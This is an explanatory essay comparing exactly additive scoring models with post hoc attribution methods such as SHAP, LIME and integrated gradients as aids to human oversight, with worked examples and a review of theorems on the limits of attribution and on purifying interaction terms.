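# Do exactly additive scoring models support oversight better than post hoc explanations?

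## Additive scorers, post hoc explanations and the work of an overseer

Hospitals, lenders, courts and online platforms use machine-learning models that turn the recorded facts of a case into a score, such as a patient's risk of dying, an applicant's risk of default or a post's rank in a feed. Whoever is responsible for the model, whether an auditor, a clinician, a platform employee or an AI developer, needs to notice when it goes wrong and be able to correct it. One way to help is to build the model so that its score is a sum of separate terms, each of which a person can inspect. Another is to train whatever model predicts best, often a neural network, and then estimate how much each input contributed to its output.

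Additive scorers and post hoc explanations produce much the same display, a list of inputs with a number beside each. But they derive the numbers differently, which affects what an overseer can do with them.

### The additive form

An additive model has the form

g(E[y]) = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fn(xn)

The x's are features, or recorded facts such as age or blood pressure. E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability of a yes, and b is a constant. Each f is a shape function, a curve giving the points that the model adds for each value of one feature. The link function g converts the expected outcome to the scale on which the points are added. *Generalized Additive Models* (Hastie and Tibshirani, 1986) introduced this class of models, still called GAMs, by replacing the straight-line terms of ordinary regression with smooth curves.

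For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual scale is log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability p divided by 1 − p, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0, 73% to about +1, and 27% to about −1. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a model can add up any number of points and still convert the total into a probability between 0 and 1.

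Take an invented model of the risk that a patient dies in hospital, with three features:

| Term | Full model | Asthma term deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Age | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Blood pressure | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Asthma | −0.5 | none |
| Total log-odds | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Risk of death | 27% | 38% |

A negative term for asthma looks wrong to anyone with medical training, and researchers did find one in a real model of pneumonia deaths. An overseer who distrusts the term can delete it, knowing in advance that this patient's log-odds will rise by exactly 0.5, which here raises the risk by 11 percentage points. For a second patient with asthma, whose risk is already 95%, the same deletion raises it only to 97%. The odds grow by a factor of about 1.65 in both cases, but that adds little probability when the risk is already near 100%. The sum is exact in log-odds but not in probability,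 so a chart telling clinicians that asthma "takes 11 points off the risk" would be wrong for the second patient.

The zero point of each curve is a convention. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, subtract from every curve its average over the training data, so +0.9 for age means 0.9 more than the average patient receives for age. Deleting the asthma term then gives every patient the average asthma contribution. Giving every patient the contribution of someone without asthma would be a slightly different correction.

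Additive models differ mostly in how their curves are derived. The simplest is the point scorecard, which Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defines as a linear model with few terms and whole-number points. Criminologists were drawing up such cards by hand in 1928, and physicians have produced hundreds. One machine-learned card that Rudin reproduces uses five items on age and prior arrests to predict re-arrest within three years of release. Totals of 0, 1 and 2 correspond to risks of 26.9%, 50% and 73.1%, so each point is one unit of log-odds.

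The curves in a spline GAM are splines, which *Additive Models Explained* (2025) describes as piecewise polynomials, typically of degree three at most. The paper also covers two newer types of additive model. The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, builds each curve from many small decision trees. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released it as open-source software in *InterpretML*. Training cycles through the features one at a time, in steps so small that the order of the features does not matter, and each finished curve works as a lookup table. The neural additive model of Agarwal and colleagues gives every feature its own neural network and trains the networks together. Each network receives a single number, so a plot of its output against that number shows everything it does.

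Sometimes the effect of one feature depends on another, as when high blood pressure matters more at some ages than at others. A sum of single-feature curves cannot express this. GA2Ms add pairwise terms, each a function of two features, but these make the model harder to read, since 30 features allow 435 pairs. EBM software automatically selects a subset of pairs. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, instead fit a term for every pair. They left out three-feature terms because these required too much computation and brought no significant gain in early trials.

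The sum can also be the last step of an opaque model. With an additive head, a neural network computes a set of named quantities and a final layer adds up their contributions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs that has such a layer. Its score for each candidate word is a sum of contributions from human-readable concepts plus a remainder that no concept accounts for. A person can inspect this sum more easily than the computation that produces the quantities going into it.

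### Estimating contributions after training

Post hoc attribution explains one output of a finished model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME, which makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by removing words from a text or greying out patches of an image. LIME records the model's output for each copy, then fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The small model's coefficients are the explanation. They describe how the large model behaves near this input and may be quite wrong elsewhere.

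SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), starts from the average prediction and reveals the features of a case one by one, recording how much the expected prediction changes at each step. If features interact or are correlated, the size of a step depends on which features came before it. SHAP therefore averages over all possible orders, a rule known in game theory as the Shapley value. The number of feature subsets doubles with every added feature, so software usually has to approximate. Someone must also decide how to fill in the features not yet revealed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) contrasts drawing the missing values from a reference distribution, regardless of the rest of the case, with drawing them from cases that match the features already revealed. The two methods agree only when the features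 are independent.

Saliency maps are the usual tool for images. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented them as maps of the areas that distinguish a given class. The basic version takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel, which is the rate at which the score changes when the pixel changes very slightly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a small example of how this fails. A model's output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the method gives the input no credit, even though it alone determined the output.

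Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a baseline, such as an all-black image. The method averages the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies each input's average gradient by that input's change from the baseline. In the example it returns 1, the whole change in the output. In general the attributions sum to the difference between the model's outputs at the actual input and at the baseline, a property called completeness.

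Exactly computed SHAP values also add up to the prediction once the average prediction is included, so this property does not distinguish an additive model from a post hoc attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a model that returns the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs change from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients credit the whole change to the first input, while Shapley averaging credits half to each. Both attributions add up to the change, and the model provides no basis for choosing between them because it never computed a contribution for either input. In an additive model of single-feature terms, the only choice left is where to put the zero of each curve. The two approaches can also coincide. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with independent features, SHAP returns the model's own terms, measured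 from their averages.

Sarpong and Commey conclude from their survey that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that anyone who publishes an attribution should state its assumptions. The choice of assumptions has practical consequences. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Four jobs

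The importance of the difference between additive scorers and post hoc explanations depends on the overseer's task. An overseer has to find faults, explain individual decisions, correct the model and verify the corrections. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at another.

The fault is often a spurious feature, an input that predicts the label in the training data for a reason that will not hold where the model is used. An overseer can read every curve of an additive model before any case arises, and Agarwal and colleagues note that with few inputs the whole model fits on a single page. Post hoc methods can also find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training examples,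 nearly always in those on atheism. Finding a fault this way depends on the overseer choosing a case whose explanation reveals it. However, Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that an additive model with hundreds or thousands of active features may be impossible for anyone to understand, even though every weight is visible.

To account for a single decision, an overseer must tell a patient, a loan applicant or a court what moved the score. With an EBM, the overseer can look up each term and list the terms by size. SHAP and LIME produce a list that looks the same, but its entries are estimates that depend on the choices described above.

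Additive models have the largest advantage over post hoc explanations when an overseer needs to correct the model. The overseer can delete or redraw one curve in an additive model and leave the rest unchanged. A post hoc attribution is not part of the model, so editing it does not change the model. The developer has to remove the input, change the data or retrain, using the explanation as a hint about where to start. This worked in one of Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments, where non-experts greatly improved a text classifier by using LIME to choose which features to drop.

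The overseer must then verify the correction. After an edit to an additive model, the change in each case's log-odds must equal the change in the edited term, which anyone can check with arithmetic. This check doesn't show whether a second feature, such as a record of inhaler prescriptions, still carries the same signal as the asthma term did. With an opaque model, the overseer retrains it and runs the explainer again, but if the new explanation looks better, either the model or the explainer's behaviour may be the cause. Sundararajan and colleagues cite the difficulty of telling a fault in the model from a fault in the attribution method as their reason for arguing from axioms instead of experiments. Under both approaches, the overseer has to test the corrected model on new cases.

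### Causal and semantic faithfulness

An explanation can misstate what a variable does to the output or what the variable means. Madsen and colleagues define these two failures separately.

Causal faithfulness has three conditions in their account. The variables named in the explanation must be part of the computation that produces the output (nativeness). The explanation must predict the effect of an intervention in advance, to within a stated tolerance (agreement). The intervention must also be of a kind that training prepared the model for (validity), since otherwise the observed effect reflects how the model extrapolates to inputs unlike its training data.

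Semantic faithfulness requires each variable's description to state correctly what the variable encodes. Together, the described variables must account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the remainder must be reported.

An exact sum has nativeness and perfect agreement for its own terms, because the explanation and the computation are the same sum. In the hospital example, removing the asthma term raises the log-odds by 0.5, exactly as the explanation predicts. Validity still depends on the edit. A model trained on adults will return a number for a newborn, but that number will mean little. The guarantee also applies only to the terms. In an additive head, it covers changes to a named quantity inside the network, but not changes to the words of the prompt, whose effects pass through the opaque layers first. The asthma term describes how a recorded diagnosis changes the score,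 and the guarantee does not extend to how asthma affects the patient.

An exactly additive score does not guarantee semantic faithfulness, meaning that each variable's label accurately describes what it encodes. Madsen and colleagues imagine a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes information about gender. The explanation correctly predicts how the output changes when someone turns the variable down, but the label is still misleading. Researchers call this concept leakage. Columns in a table are less prone to it because people defined them, but a column headed "asthma" may actually record whether a doctor wrote down the diagnosis, which depends on who examined the patient and how closely. Agarwal and colleagues state in a footnote that additive models are interpretable only if their features are interpretable.

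Post hoc methods can meet these conditions in principle. Madsen and colleagues grant this, though they have a stake in the question because they built a rival design. But they argue that ordinary training does nothing to guarantee it, so the overseer must establish agreement and validity separately for each model and method.

### The case against post hoc explanation and the case for it

Rudin's paper is the best-known argument for using interpretable models outright in high-stakes decisions. Rudin reasons that if an explanation matched the original model completely, it would be the original model, and nobody would need the opaque version. Any explanation worth having alongside the model must therefore be wrong in some cases. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time misleads in the other 10%, and nothing indicates which cases those are.

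An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs but be wrong about what causes them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict re-arrest. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, included race among the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, the fitted model tracked the scores without showing how COMPAS computes them. An overseer who uses an explainer with an opaque model also has two models to troubleshoot.

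Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate than opaque ones, at least for structured data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from interpreting results and repairing the data. Rudin suggests a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well.

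*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), a later critique, goes further and describes post hoc explanations as approximations of a system's output by a separate mechanism with no formal connection to the model. This is too strong as a description of every method, since integrated gradients use the model's own gradients and provably sum to a difference in its output. Rudin's fidelity argument shows that an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, but not that what remains is useless for a given job.

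*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that these explanations benefit clinicians even though they only approximate the model's reasoning. It cites a study in which radiologists working with AI identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with saliency masks than with the black box alone, because they followed correct predictions and overruled wrong ones more often. Another study found that explanations helped users predict how a model's output would change with its input, which is a modest, functional kind of understanding. The paper adds that science relies on idealised models that are literally false, and that medicine relies on experts whose stated reasons often do not match how they reached a judgement.

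Oh makes a similar argument, based on the same comparison with experts, in *Position*, a 2024 workshop paper on machine learning in science. Oh argues that approximate explanations can justify belief as long as researchers state their limits and test them empirically, and explicitly excludes methods that do no better than random attribution.

The comparison with experts loses some force when a hospital can choose a model whose reasoning it can print out and edit, since no radiologist offers that. It may be able to buy a risk model of this kind. Hatherley and colleagues also concede that post hoc explanations may fail to expose spurious correlations, can increase uncritical reliance on the machine, and have in some studies led to worse results than no explanation. They suggest countermeasures, such as making clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Their evidence concerns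 a clinician deciding whether to accept one output, and they do not argue that the clinician could repair the model or check a repair. Rudin is concerned with those tasks, and also with the judge or doctor who must combine a score with facts the model never received.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether an interpretable model of similar accuracy exists for the task. Rudin reports that she has never found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box, but that experience comes from healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, where most data come in tables. She accepts that deep learning brought major gains for images, and argues only that designers can build some forms of interpretability into the networks.

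## What is proved about post hoc attributions

When no additive model is accurate enough for a task, an overseer has to rely on post hoc attributions and needs to know which conclusions they support. Several theorems, most of them about SHAP, limit those conclusions. A model with two inputs is enough to show the problem.

### The Shapley formula on two inputs

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, write the Shapley value of feature i as

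φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features without i. There are n features, and |S| of them are in S. In SHAP, v(S) is the model's expected output when the features in S have their values for the case at hand and the others are unknown. The right-hand bracket is therefore the change in expected output from learning the value of feature i. The left-hand bracket is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

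In the model f = x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2, each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The output is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 4 when both are 1, so the average is 1.5. When both inputs are 1, learning x1 first raises the expected output by 1, from 1.5 to 2.5. Learning x1 after x2 raises it by 1.5, from 2.5 to 4. The Shapley value of x1 is the mean of these two increases, 1.25. By symmetry, x2 also receives 1.25, and the two values sum to 2.5, the difference between the output of 4 and the average of 1.5.

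Suppose an overseer wants to know how much the score changes if x1 is set to 0. At (1, 1), x1's attribution is 1.25 and the score falls by 3. At (1, 0), its attribution is 0.75 and the score falls by 1. No single conversion factor turns both attributions into the correct score changes.

| Model and case | Shapley value of x1, compared with the average | Shapley value of x1, compared with (0, 0) | Fall in score when x1 changes to 0 |
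|---|---|---|---|
| f at (1, 1) | 1.25 | 2 | 3 |
| f at (1, 0) | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| g at (1, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| g at (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Part of the gap arises because SHAP compares x1 = 1 with an average over inputs where x1 is equally likely to be 0 or 1, while the overseer compares it with 0. A single-reference value function, as Sarpong and Commey call it, removes this part by filling in unknown features from one fixed case, here (0, 0). The attribution to x1 is then correct at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) it is 2 when the true effect is 3.

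The rest of the gap comes from the interaction. Changing x1 from 0 to 1 raises the score by 1 when x2 is 0 and by 3 when x2 is 1, and Shapley values average the two effects. No rule that makes the attributions add up could avoid a gap here, because setting either x1 or x2 alone to 0 at (1, 1) lowers the score by 3. These two effects sum to 6, but f(1, 1) and f(0, 0) differ by only 4.

Recomputing SHAP after the change does not solve the problem. When the case moves from (1, 1) to (0, 1), the attribution of x1 falls by 2.5, from 1.25 to −1.25. The attribution of x2 falls by the remaining 0.5, although x2 has not changed.

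The additive model g = x1 + x2 does not have this difficulty. Its curve for x1, measured from the curve's average, is −0.5 at x1 = 0 and +0.5 at x1 = 1. The difference of 1 is the change in the score, whatever the value of x2. The model f is itself a GA2M, and an overseer who can read its pairwise term can work out both the 3 and the 1, although the same function can be split into terms in more than one way.

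### One attribution, opposite behaviours

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves a much more general result, which covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. Completeness is the adding-up property of integrated gradients, except that the baseline output may be an average over many cases. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature receives what it would receive if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Any method that has both is exactly right about an additive model, in the sense that each feature receives the height of its curve above the average.

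A single attribution reveals little about how the score would change if the input changed. Suppose a loan model has one input x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an applicant is at 0.5. The model might output x, 1 − x, or 0.5 for everyone. In all three cases, the applicant's score and the average score are both 0.5, so every complete method attributes the difference between them, 0, to x. But raising x would raise the score in the first case, lower it in the second and leave it unchanged in the third.

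The general proof extends this idea to any behaviour of the model in a neighbourhood of the case and any number for the attribution. It keeps the model unchanged inside the neighbourhood and changes it outside until its average over the baseline differs from the output for the case by exactly the chosen number. The resulting model has both the chosen behaviour and the chosen attribution. The same attribution is therefore compatible with any two local behaviours that an overseer might want to tell apart.

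This construction requires the feature to vary continuously, or at least to take more than a few values. Some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood, and when the baseline is the training data, one example outside it is enough. The model class must also include the bent models. These are piecewise linear, so the class of standard neural networks with ReLU units includes them.

Bilodeau and colleagues state their result as a limit on hypothesis tests. An overseer looks at the attribution for one case and decides between two hypotheses, for example that the model's output rises or that it falls as the applicant's credit score rises. Specificity and sensitivity are the probabilities of deciding correctly under each hypothesis, each calculated for the model that makes it lowest. The theorem is that these two probabilities cannot sum to more than 1, the total an overseer would get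 by tossing a coin.

The theorem covers two questions that overseers often ask. One is whether an applicant should raise or lower a feature to get a better result, which is known as recourse. The other is whether the model uses a spurious feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. That inference is invalid without further assumptions about the model. An overseer who retrains a model to ignore a watermark also needs such assumptions to conclude from an attribution of zero for the watermark's pixels that the retraining worked.

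The theorem shows that completeness and linearity do not help an attribution method answer questions about changing a feature. Some summaries make it sound broader. Sarpong and Commey, for example, describe it as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but SHAP satisfies both completeness and linearity. Plain gradients, which are not complete, correctly identify whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change. SHAP can fail even at this, because its values also depend on how the model behaves at baseline cases far from the one being explained.

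The theorem also concerns the attribution for only one case at a time. An overseer who plots the SHAP values of many cases against a feature has more information, and for an additive model would recover the feature's whole curve. The three loan models above are all additive, since they have only one input, so a list of the terms for a single patient has the same weakness as a list of SHAP values, even when the terms come from an EBM, and the overseer has to look at the curve to know what a change would do.

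### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Overseers also use attributions to rank features by overall importance, often by averaging absolute SHAP values over many cases. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no such ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated. A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model relies on it more. A stable ranking stays the same when the model is retrained. A complete ranking orders every pair of features. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to SHAP's completeness property.

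The proof takes four lines. Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio are so closely related that one trained model relies more on income and another more on the ratio. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is stable, it puts income first for both models, so it is unfaithful to the model that relies more on the ratio. Caraker and colleagues also checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

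The argument requires that retraining can produce models of both kinds. The paper argues that it will when the two features are interchangeable in the data and training involves chance but favours neither feature, so that each order occurs half the time. Correlated features can keep their order if they differ in importance. In loan data from the company Lending Club, a borrower's age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable. Removing chance from training also prevents flips. With random sampling of rows and columns turned off, 50 runs of XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, gave identical rankings, though a change in the data could still alter them.

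To find out how common instability is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if it had a pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 that more than 10% of the models ranked in the less common order. Fifty-two datasets, or 68%, were unstable, including 40 of the 43 with at least 20 features.

The 68% figure counts datasets with any unstable correlated pair of features, however unimportant, although the paper's introduction presents it as the share in which the most important feature changes. The paper calls the figure a lower bound because a test with 20 models will often miss a borderline pair, but the test can also overcount. By the paper's calculation, a pair whose less common order has a true frequency of 5% will cross the threshold by chance 7.5% of the time, and a dataset with dozens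 of such pairs has many chances to be called unstable.

Still, the effect on individuals can be large. In a simulation of lending with five correlated income features, the main reason given for rejection depended on which of 25 models the explanation came from for 43% of 6,602 rejected applicants. *Signal or noise?*, a study of neural networks that classify electrocardiograms, found an average correlation of just 0.52 between the attribution maps of networks that differed only in random seed.

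Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy called DASH, which trains many models and averages their SHAP importances. Interchangeable features then tie, which makes the ranking more stable but less complete. In simulated data, averaging 25 models reduced how often correlated pairs changed order from 16–19% to 3–4%. Some real pairs need far more models. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour cells with a correlation of 0.98 still changed order 30% of the time with 25 models. The paper reports no changes with 50 models, but only 50 had been trained, so there was probably no second average to compare. According to the paper's formula, reducing the rate for this pair to 5% would take about 120 models.

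A DASH ranking also describes what models trained in a certain way tend to rely on, which may differ from what the deployed model relies on. For debugging a deployed model, the paper recommends reporting that model's own SHAP values with a warning about instability.

The theorem also applies to retrained additive models. The proof requires only that each feature has a number and that retraining can reverse the order of two of these numbers. The size of a feature's term in an additive model is such a number. Caraker and colleagues also derive the instability for linear models. The lasso, a way of fitting linear models that sets many weights to zero, gives all the weight in a correlated group to one feature. EBMs, which train in small steps, should divide the weight more evenly, but a complete ranking must still put one of two nearly equal terms first.

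Additive models have two practical advantages. Averaging the curves of 25 additive models produces another additive model, so an organisation can deploy the average, and the averaged curves will describe the model in use. More importantly, editing a curve requires no retraining, so the correction cannot reorder the other terms. When an opaque model is retrained to correct it and its attributions change, the overseer cannot tell from one new model whether the correction or the new random seed caused the change.

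### A score of zero for the feature that decides the output

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, construct models in which SHAP gives no credit to the only feature that matters for a case. One version of their simplest example has these outputs:

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | −5 |

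The inputs are again independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. For the case (1, 1), SHAP assigns 0 to x1 and 1 to x2. Yet changing x2 alone leaves the output at 1, while changing x1 alone raises it to 3. SHAP assigns 0 to x1 because learning x1 first raises the expected output from 0 to 1, learning it after x2 lowers the expected output from 2 to 1, and these two changes cancel.

A score can mislead even when the numbers are not carefully chosen to make it exactly zero. If the output for (0, 0) were −4 instead of −5, x1 would receive −0.125 and x2 0.875, which would mislead an overseer almost as badly.

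The group's earlier counterexamples were classifiers whose class labels had to be treated as numbers, so critics could call them artificial. The 2024 paper extends the result to classifiers with yes-or-no inputs and outputs and to models that predict a quantity. The result holds even for smooth models and for Lipschitz-continuous models, whose output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input.

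Whether SHAP measures relevance incorrectly depends on the definition of relevance. Létoffé and colleagues use a logical definition, stated in their 2026 overview. A feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. In the table, x1 = 1 guarantees an output of 1, so x1 is relevant and x2 is irrelevant.

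Under this definition, a guarantee has to hold for every combination of inputs, including combinations that never occur in practice. A feature needed only to exclude one such combination counts as relevant, just like a feature that decides most cases. A feature can also be relevant even if changing it alone has no effect on the output. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. At (1, 1), both inputs are relevant because each guarantees the output by itself, but changing either one alone leaves the output at 1.

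The counterexample does not depend on these peculiarities, because under both tests x1 matters and x2 does not. SHAP instead measures how much learning a feature's value shifts the expected output. Learning that x2 is 1 shifts it from 0 to 2. That might help someone predict the output from incomplete information, but it would mislead an overseer who wants to know which feature to change. Létoffé and colleagues propose fixing this by keeping the Shapley formula and replacing the expected output v with a function derived from the logical definition.

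*Explainable AI needs formalization* applies a different standard: a feature deserves credit only if it is statistically associated with the target. It objects that Shapley values, SHAP and LIME all give credit to suppressor variables, which have no such association. Suppose a faulty thermometer adds a random error to each reading and also records the size of the error. The error has no association with fever, but a good model will subtract it from the reading. An additive model fails this standard too, because it needs a term for the error. An overseer who deleted that term because the error is unrelated to fever would make the predictions worse.

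### Worst cases and direct checks

The results of Bilodeau and of Létoffé concern models that could exist but that training may rarely produce. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theorem does not settle this, but offer two kinds of evidence that the problem is not limited to the worst case.

One result concerns a very simple family of models, a·xⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, with a suitable baseline, any complete and linear attribution has the opposite sign from the slope 25% to 50% of the time. An overseer who assumed that raising a feature with a positive attribution would raise the score would be wrong at least that often.

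The other is an experiment on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. The researchers trained ten neural networks on each dataset and used attributions to answer questions about recourse and spurious features, then compared the answers with what the networks did when the features changed. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but on images no method clearly beat guessing. The image tests changed one pixel at a time, but an overseer would more likely ask about a whole region, such as a watermark.

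A better defence of attributions is that an overseer need not rely on them alone. The overseer can use them to choose which features to investigate, then change those features and run the model again. For the model f, this gives the correct effects of 3 and 1. In the example from Létoffé and colleagues, it would show that the zero is misleading, provided the overseer also tested features with low scores.

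Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such direct checks and prove how many model runs the checks require. Their procedure tries random changes and reports a dependence only if it sees a large enough effect, so it never raises a false alarm. Suppose the output can change no faster than the input, and the overseer wants to know whether moving a feature by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five runs give a better than 90% chance of detecting such an effect for one feature. For ten features that may act together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the same chance requires about 20,000 runs, and the requirement grows exponentially with the number of features.

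Direct checks require access to the model, so an outside auditor who receives only a printed explanation cannot run them. The altered inputs must also resemble the cases the model was trained on, or the result will mean little. The checks do not resolve the instability that Caraker and colleagues describe, because two retrained models may really behave differently, and accurate checks will then confirm the difference.

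A check on an opaque model also establishes only what happens in the case tested. In an additive model without pairwise terms, a given change to a feature changes the sum by the same amount in every case. An overseer can therefore examine ten features one at a time, without searching for combinations.

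## What is proved about additive models

An overseer can calculate how much an edit to an additive model will change each score before running the edited model. Proving this takes one line of arithmetic. The harder results concern which terms to edit when several sets of terms describe the same model, and which questions remain difficult even when every term is visible.

### What the sum guarantees

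In a model without pairwise terms, changing feature j from the value u to the value v moves the score by

fj(v) − fj(u)

whatever the other features are, because every other term is the same before and after and cancels. Replacing the curve fj with a new curve hj moves each case's score by hj(xj) − fj(xj). Deleting a term means replacing its curve with zero. Edits to several curves add up, in any order.

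An overseer can therefore use stored scores to calculate how a change to the model would affect a whole population. Suppose the hospital in the invented example sends an alert when a patient's risk of death exceeds 30%, which corresponds to log-odds of −0.85. Deleting the asthma term, worth −0.5, would trigger new alerts for asthma patients whose log-odds are now between −1.35 and −0.85, a risk of about 21% to 30%. Changing one feature's value also can't move anyone's score by more than the distance between the lowest and highest points of that feature's curve.

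With pairwise terms, the change in score also includes fjk(v, xk) − fjk(u, xk) for every feature k that is paired with j. The effect therefore differs between cases, but the overseer can still calculate it using only the terms and the case's values for the paired features.

### One function, many sets of curves

Pairwise terms create a new difficulty, because for any numbers a and b

x1·x2 = (x1 − a)(x2 − b) + b·x1 + a·x2 − ab

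The right-hand side has a different pairwise term and different single-feature terms, but the same value. The earlier example f = x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2, with inputs of 0 or 1, can therefore take all of these forms:

| a and b | Step in x1's curve from 0 to 1 | Pairwise term | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 2(x1 + 1)(x2 + 1) | −2 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 2(x1 + 0.5)(x2 + 0.5) | −0.5 |
| 0 | +1 | 2·x1·x2 | 0 |
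| 0.5 | +2 | 2(x1 − 0.5)(x2 − 0.5) | −0.5 |
| 1 | +3 | 2(x1 − 1)(x2 − 1) | −2 |

All five forms give the same output for every input, so the true effect of raising x1 is still 1 or 3, depending on x2. But an auditor who looked only at x1's curve might conclude that x1 lowers the score, has no effect, or raises it.

Deleting the curve for x1 also has a different effect in each form. It subtracts 3 points from the score of a case with x1 = 1 in the last form and changes nothing in the form with a step of 0. The results still differ if the pairwise term is deleted as well, because the remaining curve for x2 can have a step anywhere from −1 to +3, depending on the form. The overseer can predict the result of each edit exactly, but "remove the effect of x1" does not specify which edit to make.

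*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) proposes writing the model so that its pairwise terms hold as little as possible. Functional ANOVA splits a function into terms so that each pairwise term averages to zero over either feature while the other stays fixed. Each pairwise term then contains only what single-feature curves cannot express.

Lengerich and colleagues' algorithm stores a pairwise term as a table, with a row for each value of one feature and a column for each value of the other. It subtracts each row's mean from the row and adds that mean to the curve for the row's feature. It then does the same with the columns, and repeats both steps until every row and column mean is zero. Finally, it moves the mean of each curve into the constant. The model's output stays the same because the algorithm adds back elsewhere whatever it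 subtracts. They prove that the amount left to move shrinks at least as fast as if it halved at every step.

In the example, the table for 2·x1·x2 holds a 2 where both inputs are 1 and zeros elsewhere. If all four combinations are equally common, the row for x1 = 1 has a mean of 1, and moving that mean into x1's curve raises the curve's step from 1 to 2. Moving the column means into x2's curve then leaves +0.5 in the table where the inputs agree and −0.5 where they differ, as in the form with a = b = 0.5.

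The row means depend on how common each value is. If the inputs are independent, the purified step for x1 is 1.2 when x2 is 1 in 10% of cases and 2.8 when x2 is 1 in 90% of cases. Two hospitals running the same model on different patients would get different purified curves, and both would be correct, since each gives the average effect of x1 among that hospital's patients. An auditor who reads a purified curve needs to know whose data determined the weights in these averages.

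Lengerich and colleagues found that purification changed the effects displayed by several real models. Before purification, the pairwise term for latitude and longitude in boosted trees fitted to California house prices placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. In models trained to imitate COMPAS, purification made the signs of the boosted trees' single-feature effects agree much more closely with those in other additive models, though the size of the effects varied with the weighting. GA2M software reduces the problem by fitting single-feature curves before pairwise terms. In its model of deaths in intensive care, purification hardly moved the age curve but considerably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory value that appears in many pairs.

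Whether a model needs a pairwise term depends on the scale of the score. The product x1·x2 needs one, but its logarithm, log x1 + log x2, does not. The claim that a model "has no interactions" is therefore true only on the scale where the model adds its terms.

### How SHAP divides the terms

In the same example, with all combinations equally common, the SHAP value of x1 is its purified curve plus half the purified pairwise term. At (1, 1), the curve is 1 above its average and the pairwise term is 0.5, so the SHAP value is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. At (1, 0), the pairwise term is −0.5, so the SHAP value is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

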